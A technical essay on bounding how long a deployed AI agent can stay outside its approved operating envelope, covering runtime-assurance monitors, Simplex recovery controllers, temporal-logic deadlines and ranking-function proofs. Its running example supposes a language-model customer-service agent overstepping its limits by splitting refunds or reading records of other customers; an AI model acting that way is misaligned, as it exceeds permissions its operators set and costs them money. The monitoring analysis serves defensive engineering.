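# Bounding how long a deployed AI agent can remain outside its approved operating envelope

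## Operating envelopes, excursions and the means of return

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Whoever deploys an agent usually sets limits on what it may do. For example, a drone may fly only along one route, and a software assistant may open only certain files and spend up to a certain sum. The operating envelope is the set of states and actions approved for the deployment. Agents sometimes leave this envelope, and an excursion is the period from an exit to the next return. Engineers who cannot rule out excursions can still try to bound how long they last.

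Most of the relevant theory comes from control engineering, particularly runtime assurance, which protects a system in operation by monitoring an unverified controller and overriding it when needed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues consider runtime assurance an attractive way to bound learned controllers, which are often too complex to be proved safe themselves.

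### What an envelope limits

The subject uses four terms from control theory. The state x is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as position, speed and battery charge. The policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action u from the state. A disturbance w is any influence on the state that the controller does not choose, such as wind. The dynamics f are the law by which the present state, action and disturbance produce the next state. One step is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where u(t) = π(x(t)).

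An envelope can restrict the agent's state (stay in this corridor, below this speed), its actions (use these tools, spend no more than this), or the conditions of use (daylight and moderate wind). Conditions are easy to overlook because an agent can fall outside them without doing anything, such as when the wind rises above the approved limit. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) ask developers to verify that the operating domain they assumed when they built the monitor and the fallback matches the domain in which the aircraft actually flies.

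An agent that starts inside its envelope may not always be able to stay there. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set stays in it at every later time. A set is control invariant if some controller within the limits of the actuators can make it forward invariant. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that satisfy the stated limits at this moment, from the safe set, which is a part of the constraint set that the controller can keep invariant. The viability kernel is the largest control invariant part of the constraint set.

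Their example is a vehicle heading for a wall with an acceleration of at most one unit in either direction. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes a distance of v²/2, so at distance d from the wall the vehicle is in the viability kernel only if v² ≤ 2d. At a distance of 8, the highest safe speed is 4. At speed 5 the vehicle would need 12.5 units to stop, so no controller could prevent a collision, even though the vehicle has not yet broken any limit.

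If the wall is replaced by the edge of an approved corridor, the same vehicle crosses the edge at speed 3, comes to rest 4.5 units beyond it after 3 units of time, and needs another 3 to get back under full acceleration. The excursion lasts 6 time units, and whether it does any harm depends on what lies beyond the edge. The vehicle would hit a building 4 units out, but if there is open air for 10 units, the only consequence is that the agent spent time outside the approved area.

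At least two boundaries matter besides the edge of the envelope. The first encloses a smaller set of states, inside the envelope, that the controller can keep invariant. The second lies outside the envelope and encloses the catastrophic states and the states from which catastrophe is already unavoidable. An operator normally draws the envelope from test evidence, permissions and law, and there is no reason to expect its edge to coincide with either boundary. Recovery has to happen between the edge of the envelope and the second boundary.

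### The Simplex architecture

The usual means of return is the Simplex architecture, which has two controllers and a switch between them. In each control cycle, the unverified controller reads the state and proposes an action. The monitor checks the state, the proposal or both against a switching condition to determine, from what it can observe, whether the agent is outside its limits or about to be. If the check passes, the switch sends the proposal on unchanged. If it fails, the switch makes the handover, disconnecting the unverified controller and connecting a simpler recovery controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. The monitor keeps checking and can return control to the unverified controller when a release condition holds.

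The switching condition can come from a safe set that engineers compute in advance or from a simulation on board. In the simulation version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the software predicts the state the proposed action would lead to, then simulates the recovery controller from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action only if every simulated state stays within the constraints and the last one falls in a backup set, a small region already known to be invariant, such as a safe hover or a holding circle. Otherwise the recovery controller takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.

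When a recovery system returns control is a separate design decision. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the boundary violation has cleared, and may then chatter, switching back and forth between normal and recovery control at the boundary. A latched system keeps control until a further condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular configuration or a human operator's consent. Auto GCAS latches temporarily, keeping control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

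This approach is attractive because the safety argument does not depend on how the unverified controller works, though it does depend heavily on the other parts. Brat and Pai want developers to verify the recovery function from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it. They add that conditions which disable the primary system must not also disable the monitor or the fallback. This second requirement is hard to meet in practice, and I would guess it is hardest where both controllers share sensors. For example, a positioning fault that steers a drone out of its corridor may also lead the monitor to place the drone inside it.

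*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, gives a worked example for unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). A fixed-wing aircraft follows a machine-generated flight path inside a circular region, which is surrounded by a warning region and then a no-fly area. When the monitor finds the aircraft in the warning region, a trusted controller turns it to face the centre and flies it straight back. The monitor samples the aircraft's state at least every τ seconds, so the aircraft can travel up to τ√(Vx² + Vy²) past the circle's edge before the monitor detects it, where Vx and Vy are its greatest speeds in the two directions. If both speeds are 10 m per second and the monitor samples every half second, this distance is about 7 m. Slagel and colleagues make the warning region wide enough for this distance plus twice the largest turning radius.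 They then use a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to establish that the aircraft stays out of the no-fly area.

They also prove a general rule for showing that some run of the system returns to the permitted region after a violation. Other runs of the same system may still take very long to return, or never return. A time bound has to cover all runs, or all but a stated fraction of them.

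### How ASTM names the parts

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the architecture into a published practice, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), designation F3269-21. It addresses unmanned aircraft with functions, including machine learning, that have not gone through the usual aerospace assurance process. Different authors use different terms for the parts of the architecture, but the parts correspond closely.

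| Part | ASTM | Hobbs and colleagues | Slagel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | Complex Function | Primary controller | Advanced controller |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Boundary monitor | Runtime monitor |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Decision logic | Switch mechanism |
| Recovery controller | Recovery Function | Backup controller | Reversionary controller |

ASTM adds an Input Manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor and the Recovery Function use it. A person may serve as the Complex Function or a Recovery Function.

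Two limits divide the operating space. Crossing the inner limit, the Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold, activates a Recovery Function, and crossing the outer limit, the Predefined Bounds, counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The system is in the Nominal Region when it is within the threshold and in the Recovery Region when it is between the two limits. If a designer places the threshold at the edge of the operating envelope, an excursion is a stay in the Recovery Region. If the designer places it further in, the Recovery Function sometimes takes over while the agent is still inside its envelope, which interrupts the agent more often.

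ASTM distinguishes four cases: the system never leaves the Nominal Region; it leaves, recovers and returns control to the Complex Function; it leaves and fails to return, but the Recovery Function keeps it safely in the Recovery Region; or it crosses the Predefined Bounds. In the third case, the excursion does not end, yet the standard classes it as safe operation. Designers must account for the time the whole recovery process takes, from crossing the threshold, through detection, selection and start-up of the Recovery Function, to re-entry "when possible", but the requirements set no maximum for that time.

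The 2017 edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice* defined a recovery time. It ended once the recovery action had ensured that the aircraft would not violate its hard limits, which can happen well before the aircraft is back inside its operating envelope. The same edition suggested treating repeated recoveries within one mission as a possible sign that the Complex Function was performing improperly.

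ASTM also limits the guarantee to a region of coverage, which contains only the operating points that at least one monitoring function and at least one Recovery Function can each handle. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance of the complex function, whereas NASA's advisers, Brat and Pai, hold that the function's developers keep their full obligations. Brat and Pai's position seems more prudent for limiting excursions, because a poor agent will keep leaving its envelope even when the monitor is good.

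### Why staying inside is often more than anyone can guarantee

Limited actuators are the most general obstacle. An aircraft can only turn so sharply, for example, and almost any envelope contains states from which the system will leave it whatever the controller does. Hobbs and colleagues say that in general no admissible controller makes the whole constraint set invariant. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) likewise calls invariance of the constraint set unlikely under bounded inputs. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) starts from the same premise and builds on a method that instead uses a smaller set where safe inputs are guaranteed to exist.

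Approving only the smaller set is sometimes right, but methods for computing invariant sets scale badly to complex systems and may return a set far smaller than the true one, excluding states the agent could have used safely. The guarantee also holds only for the model. Hobbs and colleagues regard it as void when the real system deviates significantly from its model, through a fault or an unexpected gust, and they advise designers to plan for an effect that pushes the state out of the safe set. Their simple remedy is a stabilising backup controller that takes over whenever the state is outside the set and brings it back in. They caution that heading straight back is not always the best physical response, for instance when a collision is inevitable and the controller can only limit the damage.

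*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) points out that a system may start outside its safe set or enter a previously undetected unsafe region. Invariance guarantees only that a state that starts inside the safe set stays inside, so it provides no guarantee for a state already outside.

The limits may also conflict with the task or with each other. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. One pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.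 In other tasks, leaving a region is part of the job. *Filtering for Liveness* gives the example of a vehicle that can obtain position measurements in certain regions and may only need to return to one of them regularly.

An operator can still choose to stop the agent the first time it leaves its envelope, but an aircraft that cannot hover is unable to stop in flight. In all these cases, the useful question is how long the agent can remain outside the envelope. Answering it requires first deciding when an excursion begins and ends.

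### Two running examples

Suppose a company has approval to fly a delivery drone along a corridor. Let d be the drone's distance in metres past the nearest edge, negative while it is inside. When d becomes positive, a recovery controller takes over and steers the drone back toward the corridor. The controller reduces d by 0.5 m per second on average, regardless of where outside the corridor the drone is or what happened in earlier seconds. Wind and control together change d by at most 1 m in any second. The policy under supervision is the delivery software, the disturbance is the wind, and the catastrophic states are collisions with buildings or other aircraft.

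The return time is the time from a given state outside the envelope until the drone is next inside. These two figures give a lower limit on it, since from 12 m out the drone needs at least 12 seconds to get back. They give no certain upper limit, because a gust can push the drone a further metre out in one second and another gust can follow in the next. Given the average, a long run of bad seconds is improbable, and its probability can be calculated.

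The second example is a customer-service agent built on a language model, which reads messages and acts by calling software tools. It is allowed to read order records and issue refunds up to 50 dollars. The envelope consists mainly of limits on actions, and time is most naturally measured in steps, where a step is one message or one tool call. The state includes the conversation, the order records and the money already paid out. The dynamics are how tool calls change those records, and disturbances include tool errors and what customers write. The monitor might be a program that reads the log of tool calls. The recovery controller might be a fixed procedure or an employee that suspends the agent's permissions, cancels pending payments and corrects the records.

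The agent can be kept within one of these limits. If every refund passes through payment software that rejects any amount above 50 dollars, the agent cannot issue a refund of 80, however it reasons. But the same check allows two refunds of 40 dollars on one order, which is an excursion if the operator meant 50 dollars per order. Nor does it prevent the agent from reading the records of a customer who is not part of the conversation. The agent also has no obvious counterpart to the drone's distance d, a single quantity that shrinks on the way back. The operator can suspend the agent's permissions in a moment, but may never recover money that has reached a customer's bank account.

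## Which time is being bounded

A single flight can contain many excursions, so "how long the drone remains outside" can mean several things. Suppose the delivery drone flies for an hour and leaves its corridor three times, for 10, 40 and 10 seconds. Its longest excursion is 40 seconds, its total time outside is 60 seconds, and it spends 1.7% of the flight outside. Fifteen seconds into the second excursion, its return time is 25 seconds. A bound on one of these figures can leave the others almost unrestricted.

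### Four quantities

Let E be the envelope, and let out(t) equal 1 when the system is outside E at time t and 0 when it is inside.

- The return time from a state x outside E is T(x).
- The longest excursion M is the length of the longest unbroken period outside E in a run that starts inside.
- The total time outside over a horizon H is O(H) = ∫₀ᴴ out(t) dt.
- The long-run share of time outside is the value that O(H)/H approaches as H grows, if it settles at all.

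Only the return time depends on the current state, so it is the one figure an operator can update during an excursion. At the moment of exit, it equals the full length of the excursion.

A bound on M barely constrains the total time outside. If every excursion lasts 20 seconds and the drone spends 180 seconds inside between excursions, the share of time outside is 10%. If it spends only 1 second inside each time, the share rises to 20/21, or about 95%, although no excursion is longer. A bound on the share doesn't ensure short excursions either. If the share is 1% over a year, a single excursion could last more than three and a half days.

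Bounding the total time outside from M also requires a minimum stay inside. *Formalizing Timing Diagram Requirements in Discrete Duration Calulus* (2017) treats the two limits as separate properties of a mine-pump specification. A methane leak may persist for at most a stated number of cycles, and at least another stated number must pass between leaks. If each excursion lasts at most L and each stay inside lasts at least G, the long-run share of time outside is at most L/(L+G). In a window of length H, the total time outside is at most kL + min(L, H − k(L+G)), where k is the number of whole periods of length L+G that fit into H.

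The textbook case is a gas burner that leaks whenever its valve is open without a flame. In the version given by *Towards Approximate Model Checking DC and PDC Specifications* (2012), a sensor must detect each leak and close the valve within one second, and the valve must then stay shut for 30 seconds. The safety requirement is that leaks take up at most a twentieth of any period longer than a minute. *Duration Calculus* notes that the two design rules together imply this requirement and that engineers should prove it. The proof follows from the window formula. A 60-second window holds at most 2 seconds of leak, against an allowance of 3. The tightest case is a 63-second window, which can hold 3 seconds of leak against an allowance of 3.15. In the long run, leaks take up at most 1/31 of the time, about 3.2%. The requirement needs a minimum window length because a single leak can fill a very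 short window entirely.

Duration calculus, a logic for statements about intervals of time, can express both kinds of limit. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) gives the burner's requirement as ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20∫Leak ≤ ℓ, where ℓ is the length of an interval in seconds and ∫Leak is the total leak time within it. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) expresses a limit on one unbroken period as □(⌈occ⌉ ⇒ ℓ ≤ 100), which means that any interval throughout which a resource is occupied is at most 100 time units long.

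### Four strengths of claim

Each quantity can come with a stronger or weaker promise. For the return time, the four versions are as follows.

- Worst case: T(x) ≤ b for every disturbance within stated limits.
- Expectation: E[T(x)] ≤ m, a bound on the average over many returns from x.
- Quantile: P(T(x) ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ, a time q together with the probability that the system is back by then.
- Eventual return: T(x) is finite, with no figure attached.

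A worst-case bound implies the other three, but eventual return implies none of the others. Suppose the wind cancelled the controller's corrections on average, so that the drone's distance d from the corridor rose or fell by 1 m each second with equal probability. The drone would come back with probability 1, but its expected return time would be infinite. A quantile claim doesn't limit the longest excursions. If the drone is back within 20 seconds in 99% of excursions, the remaining 1% may last an hour or never end.

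That 99% also applies to each excursion separately. Over 100 independent excursions, the probability that every one ends within 20 seconds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An operator who wants a probabilistic bound on the longest excursion in a month therefore has to set the probability for the whole month and calculate from it the probability required for each excursion.

### τ-recurrence

Control theory already has a worst-case definition for the longest excursion. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) calls a set S control τ-recurrent if, from every state in S, some control signal makes the system always revisit S within τ. Formally, for every time t ≥ 0 there is a later time t′ with t′ − t ≤ τ and x(t′) in S. The definition requires only eventual return if τ is dropped, and is equivalent to invariance if τ is zero.

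It is not enough for the property to hold under "some control signal", because an operator needs it to hold for the controller that is actually running. *Filtering for Liveness* makes this distinction. It calls a set forward T-recurrent if trajectories under a given controller always revisit it within T, and it describes a filter that enforces this. In its example, a drone moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and can measure its position x only where sin x is not negative. It has to fly from 0 to 9π/2 and revisit a measurement region at least every π time units. The regions are separated by gaps of width π. An invariance rule would confine the drone to the first region, but the recurrence rule lets it cross each gap, though only at full speed.

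Neither definition includes a disturbance, and any headwind would make this drone late. In a worst-case claim about the drone, "always" would have to cover every sequence of gusts within the stated limits.

A system that always returns on time can still enter an unsafe region while it is away. Liu and Mallada add the condition that S must contain no state from which every control leads into the unsafe region within τ, and conclude that every τ-recurrent trajectory starting in S is safe. The condition as defined is too weak to support that conclusion. A drone hovering in its corridor meets the condition if it can avoid a nearby no-fly area, but it could also fly through that area and return within τ. Their proof relies on the stronger condition that the system cannot reach the unsafe region from S within τ under any control, and operators should ask for that condition instead.

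Recurrence also allows a drone to spend practically all its time outside its corridor, provided it enters for an instant every τ seconds. In duration calculus, a return that lasts only an instant does not interrupt the excursion, because the formula for unbroken occupation disregards isolated instants, as *Modeling Time in Computing* points out. A return of a tenth of a second counts under both definitions, so the operator must separately choose how long a return has to last.

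### Returns that last

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, build that choice into the requirement. They use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. Their formula is

R(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

Here φ is the condition for compliance, such as "the drone is in its corridor", and ¬φ is its negation. U means "until", and [0,α] requires the change to come within α units of time from now. G means "always", and [0,β) covers the next β units of time, excluding the final instant. The drone may be outside at first, but it must return within α and then stay inside for β. Chen and colleagues call the return within α recoverability and the stay for β durability. If every excursion meets the formula with α = 20 seconds and β = 180 seconds, the drone is outside at most 10% of the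 time in the long run.

The "until" in R means that only the first return counts. The simpler formula F[0,α] G[0,β) φ, where F means "at some point", accepts any return within α that lasts for β. With α = 20 and β = 60 seconds, a drone that touches the corridor after 5 seconds, leaves, and comes back for good after 12 seconds satisfies the simpler formula but fails R. The stricter formula makes sense where each crossing is itself a hazard, for instance because other aircraft fly along the edge. Elsewhere the simpler one may be enough.

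The formula G(¬φ → R(φ)) applies R throughout a flight, but only while the drone is outside. Chen and colleagues instead suggest requiring R at every moment, G R(φ), to impose both limits on each recovery. But when the drone is already inside, R requires it to stay inside for the next β, so R fails just before any exit. If β is longer than one time step, the drone therefore can't leave again after its first return without violating G R(φ).

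Their simulated delivery flight shows that two reasonable measurements can differ widely. A quadrotor had to stay at least 1.5 m from the nearest building but repeatedly came closer during an unsteady climb with a load. The longest violation lasted 4.25 seconds, 0.25 seconds over the α of 4 seconds, and the quadrotor then kept its distance for 9.8 seconds. The last violation ended 77.3 seconds into the 130-second flight.

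Returning quickly can also conflict with staying inside the envelope. In *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022) describe a car that has left its lane. Steering back hard returns it to the lane sooner, but it overshoots and leaves again, whereas steering cautiously takes longer but keeps it in the lane afterward. They measure the time until the car first complies and the time from then until the next violation. When one trajectory does better on the first measure and another does better on the second, they rank the two as equally resilient, which leaves the operator to choose.

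### Total time outside

One way to choose is to minimise the total time outside. Viability theory, which studies whether a system can stay within constraints, calls this the time crisis problem. Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, state it as the search for a control u that minimises

∫₀ᵀ 1[x(t) ∉ K] dt

where K is the permitted set, the horizon T may be infinite, and the bracketed term is 1 outside K and 0 inside. The smallest value obtainable from a starting state x₀ is the minimal time crisis function θ(x₀).

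A slower return can reduce the total time outside. The vehicle in the earlier example crosses the edge of its corridor at speed 3 and needs at least 6 time units to get back. The fastest return brings it in at speed 3 again. If the corridor is only 4 units wide, the vehicle cannot stop before the far edge, so it leaves on that side at speed 1 and spends another 2 time units outside, for a total of 8. If it brakes slightly before it re-enters, it comes back at speed 2.83, stops exactly at the far edge, and spends only about 6.003 time units outside.

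θ(x₀) describes the best possible controller, so it is a lower limit on the total time outside. If it already exceeds what the operator can accept, no recovery controller will help. It gives no upper bound for the controller in use. There is also a technical difficulty, in that the cost jumps between 0 and 1 at the boundary and the classical conditions for an optimal control do not apply directly. Bayen and Pfeiffer therefore restrict their analysis to trajectories that cross the boundary a finite number of times and never merely graze it.

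Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator to STL for checking a total rather than minimising it. The operator is true if φ holds for at least a stated total time within a window. A cap on time outside is written as a minimum for time inside, so "at most 60 seconds outside in any hour" becomes "at least 3,540 seconds inside". One of their examples is the artificial pancreas, whose user may have episodes of low blood sugar that are each brief but too frequent. They hold that plain STL cannot express such totals. With discrete time steps and a bounded window, it could in principle do so by listing every permitted combination of steps, but for realistic windows the list would be far too long to use.

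### Depth

None of the four quantities measures how far outside the envelope the agent went. For the delivery drone, duration limits distance because d changes by at most 1 m per second, so a 20-second excursion, including the return, can reach at most 10 m. The customer-service agent has no comparable limit on how far it can go in one step. If no payment software checks its refunds, twenty consecutive refunds of 51 dollars, each on a separate order, make an excursion of 20 steps and exceed the 50-dollar limit by 20 dollars in total, while a single refund of 5,000 dollars is an excursion of one step and exceeds the limit by 4,950 dollars.

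Electrical engineers set a separate time limit for each depth of violation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take their main example from IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small generators to the power grid. In any minute, the voltage may exceed 1.3 times its nominal peak for at most 16 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for at most 3 milliseconds, and 1.7 times for at most 1.6 milliseconds. It may never exceed twice the nominal peak.

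*Timed Recovery Safe Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2026) uses one rule to limit both how far a point can be outside the permitted set and how long it can stay there. The point is a trial solution to an optimisation problem, but the rule would also suit a vehicle. A clock η runs while the point is outside, and the limit on the violation, γ(τ − η), shrinks to zero as the clock reaches τ. With γ = 0.5 m per second, τ = 20 seconds and a clock that starts at zero, the delivery drone could be up to 10 m out at first and 5 m out after 10 seconds, and would have to be back inside after 20. The rule implies τ-recurrence, because a point that stayed outside for longer than τ would exceed a limit of zero. The guarantee holds only if the controller can keep the violation within the limit, and gusts could prevent that.

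### Matching the quantity to the question

| Operator's question | Quantity | Strength to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Should the backstop act now, or will the drone be back in time? | Return time from the present state | Quantile, or worst case if there are people below |
| How long must other traffic stay clear once the drone has left? | Longest excursion | Worst case, or a quantile set for the whole period of operation |
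| How much exposure can build up during a shift? | Total time outside over that horizon | Expectation for a running cost, quantile or worst case for a legal cap |
| Is the agent good enough to keep its approval? | Long-run share, read with the number of excursions | Expectation |

Eventual return appears nowhere in the last column. It is worth checking in a design because it rules out an agent that gets stuck outside, but it doesn't tell an operator how long a return will take. The excursion limit caps how long any one excursion can last, in seconds or, as in the recovery windows of some agent contracts, in steps. On its own it would allow the drone that is outside 95% of the time, so it also needs either a minimum stay inside or a cap on total time outside. Where speed does not limit depth, it needs a separate cap on depth as well.

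## Worst-case bounds from ranking functions and reachability

A worst-case bound on the drone's return time has to cover infinitely many starting positions and disturbances, so no number of test flights or simulations can establish it. Engineers can prove a bound either by finding a quantity that falls at every step outside the envelope or by computing where the recovery controller can take the drone from a whole set of starting states at once.

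### The basic bound

Let V be a function that gives every state a number of zero or more. V is a ranking function if there is a fixed decrease margin ε > 0 such that, from every state x outside the envelope E,

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε

where x⁺ is any state that can follow x under the recovery controller. The return time then satisfies T(x) ≤ V(x)/ε.

To prove this, suppose the system starts at x and takes n steps, each from a state outside E. Every step lowers V by at least ε, so after n steps V is at most V(x) − nε. V is never negative, so n cannot exceed V(x)/ε. The system must therefore reach E within V(x)/ε steps.

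Suppose the delivery drone is 9 m outside its corridor in still air, and its controller brings it 0.5 m closer every second. The distance d to the corridor's edge cannot serve as V because d is negative inside the corridor, which the definition does not allow. For example, a drone 0.2 m outside moves to 0.3 m inside in the next step, where d = −0.3. Setting V to zero everywhere inside does not work either, because V would then fall by only 0.2 in that step, which is less than ε.

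The solution is to measure the distance to a line 1 m inside the edge, which gives V = d + 1. The drone moves at most 1 m in any second, so a step from outside cannot take it past that line, and V is still at least zero after the step. Further inside, V can be zero because the condition applies only outside. With V = 10 and ε = 0.5, the drone is back within 20 seconds.

It reaches the edge after 18 seconds, so the extra metre adds 2 seconds to the bound. In still air, half a metre would be enough and would give a bound of 19 seconds, but a full metre keeps the proof valid for a controller that sometimes flies faster than 0.5 m per second. The proof could instead require V ≥ 0 only outside the envelope and allow one additional step, so that T(x) ≤ V(x)/ε + 1. With V = d, this also gives 19 seconds.

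The bound can still hold in wind. If the controller brought the drone back by 0.75 m per second in still air and the wind never reduced that by more than 0.25 m per second, ε would still be 0.5. But a single gust that could push the drone outwards would violate the condition, and random gusts of that kind require a ranking supermartingale instead.

Distance also fails as a ranking function for anything with momentum. When the vehicle from the first section leaves its corridor at speed 3, its distance p from the edge first grows to 4.5. A function that works is

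V = v + √(v² + 2p)

where v is the outward speed, which becomes negative on the way back. Under full acceleration towards the corridor, V falls by exactly 1 per unit of time. It is 6 at the exit, 3 at the turning point and 0 on return. V is simply the time the vehicle still needs.

### Terminating programs and self-stabilising systems

Computer scientists developed ranking functions to prove that programs stop. Wiedijk notes in *A large routine* that Alan Turing already had the method in June 1949, in a three-page paper on a routine that computed factorials by repeated addition. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made it a general standard of proof. To prove that a program terminates, he found a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease forever. A programmer can therefore establish a property of the whole run by checking one command at a time. Applied to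 an excursion, the method treats the recovery as the program and the return to the envelope as halting.

According to Floyd, the most obvious quantity to use is the number of steps left, or an upper bound on it. If the worst-case return time is finite from every state, it is itself a ranking function with ε = 1, so in principle the method can give the exact bound. But an engineer who already knew the worst-case return time would not need the method. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) explains that searching over all possible ranking functions is as hard as the termination problem itself, so practical tools search a limited class, such as linear combinations of the program's variables. A failed search therefore does not show that the system fails to return.

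Floyd also allowed quantities other than single numbers, provided that no sequence of them can fall forever. One example is a pair of whole numbers compared by the first number, with ties broken by the second. Suppose the customer-service agent has left three order records wrong, and an employee corrects them one at a time. The pair is the number of records not yet opened and the number of steps left on the current one. Each time the employee opens a record, the first number falls by one, but the second can take any value. The pair still falls at every step, so the work ends eventually, but this doesn't establish a time limit because nobody knows in advance how long each record will take.

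The operator can recover a time bound by limiting the jump. If no record needs more than 10 steps after the employee opens it, then 11 times the number of unopened records, plus the steps left on the current one, is an ordinary ranking function with ε = 1. Three unopened records give a bound of 33 steps. *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination* (2014) derives running-time bounds for much more general orderings and notes that deriving such a bound from a termination proof is often complicated. An operator who receives a proof of eventual return should ask which kind of ordering it uses, because only some orderings give a usable deadline.

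Self-stabilisation, from distributed computing, is even closer to the control of excursions. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, considered networks of simple machines in which each machine can observe only its neighbours. He called a network self-stabilising if it is guaranteed to reach a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next. The legitimate states correspond to the envelope. The definition guarantees an eventual return to them, and a ranking function can bound the number of moves this takes. However, Dijkstra also required every move from a legitimate state to lead to another legitimate state, and an agent that can leave its envelope again does not meet that requirement.

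### Bounds in continuous time

For a system that moves continuously, the decrease margin becomes a rate. Control engineers call a non-negative function V that falls along the system's trajectories a Lyapunov function. If dV/dt ≤ −ε outside the target and V reaches zero only there, the system arrives within time V₀/ε, where V₀ is the starting value of V, by the same argument as before. Many controllers slow down as they approach their target, so no fixed ε holds all the way. Whether they arrive in finite time depends on how sharply they slow down.

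Suppose that

dV/dt ≤ −cV^a, with c > 0 and 0 < a < 1.

By the chain rule, the derivative of V^(1−a) is (1−a)V^(−a) · dV/dt, which is at most −c(1−a). V^(1−a) therefore falls at least at a constant rate, and V reaches zero within

V^(1−a) / (c(1−a))

where V is the starting value. For example, let the drone approach the edge at a third of √d metres per second, so that c = 1/3 and a = 1/2. From 9 m out it starts at 1 m per second and has slowed to a third of a metre per second when it is 1 m away. It arrives after 3/(1/6) = 18 seconds.

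When a = 1, the speed is proportional to the remaining distance and the result is different. From dV/dt ≤ −λV it follows that V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), so it falls to any positive level v* within

ln(V/v*) / λ.

This bound grows without limit as v* approaches zero, so exponential decay gives no finite bound on the time to reach zero. If a drone aims for the edge of its corridor and covers a tenth of the remaining distance per second, it is still 0.9 m outside after 23 seconds and 9 cm outside after 46, and it never enters the corridor.

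If the controller aims for a line 1 m inside the edge instead, V starts at 10 and the drone crosses the edge when V reaches 1. With λ = 0.1 per second, this takes ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 seconds. If the line is only half a metre inside, it takes about 29 seconds. Exponential convergence, a common claim for control systems, bounds the return time only if the controller aims for a point some way inside the envelope.

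A persistent disturbance limits how small that distance can be. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) uses a version for sampled systems in which V after the next step is at most (1−λ)V + ℓ. Here λ is the fraction of V that the controller removes in one step, and ℓ is an allowance for anything that can increase V. V then decays towards ℓ/λ instead of zero and reaches any threshold above ℓ/λ in finitely many steps.

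For the drone with λ = 0.1 and one-second steps, V falls from 10 to 1 within 22 seconds if there is no wind. If gusts can add 0.05 m per second, V decays towards 0.5 and the bound rises to 28 seconds. If they can add 0.1 m per second, V decays towards 1, the edge of the corridor, so the drone is no longer guaranteed to get in.

### Computing the reachable states

Finding a suitable V takes insight into the dynamics, whereas reachability analysis relies on computation. The software starts from a set of states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in one control cycle later, then repeats this for each following cycle. If every possible trajectory has entered the envelope by cycle n, the system returns within n cycles from any state in the starting set.

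One construction in Heydari Shahna and colleagues turns such a computation into a ranking function. The software divides the states into boxes and gives rank 0 to those inside the target. A box gets rank 1 if every possible next state from it lies in a rank-0 box, rank 2 if every next state lies in a box of rank 1 or lower, and so on. Each step then lowers the rank by at least 1, so the highest rank bounds the number of steps to the target.

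The size of the boxes can determine whether the computation finds a bound. If the boxes divide the drone's distance from the corridor into half-metre intervals, each one-second step moves the drone exactly one box closer. The box from 8.5 to 9 m gets rank 18, which is the correct return time in seconds. With boxes one metre wide, a drone in the box nearest the corridor may still be in that box a second later. That box therefore gets no rank, and neither does any box farther out, so the computation gives no bound even though the drone still returns in 18 seconds.

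Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, use reachable sets to enforce deadlines. Their requirements have the form

G(ψ → F[0,t] φ)

which means that whenever ψ holds, φ must hold within t units of time. This is a bounded-liveness property. If ψ is "outside the envelope" and φ is "inside the envelope", it is a limit on the longest excursion.

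They translate the formula into a small automaton with a clock. The clock starts when ψ holds, and if it passes t before φ holds, the automaton enters a failure state that it can never leave. A missed deadline becomes one more state to avoid, and the clock reading becomes part of the system's state. A drone that is 5 m out and needs 10 seconds to get back is in a recoverable state if it has 15 seconds left, but not if it has 5.

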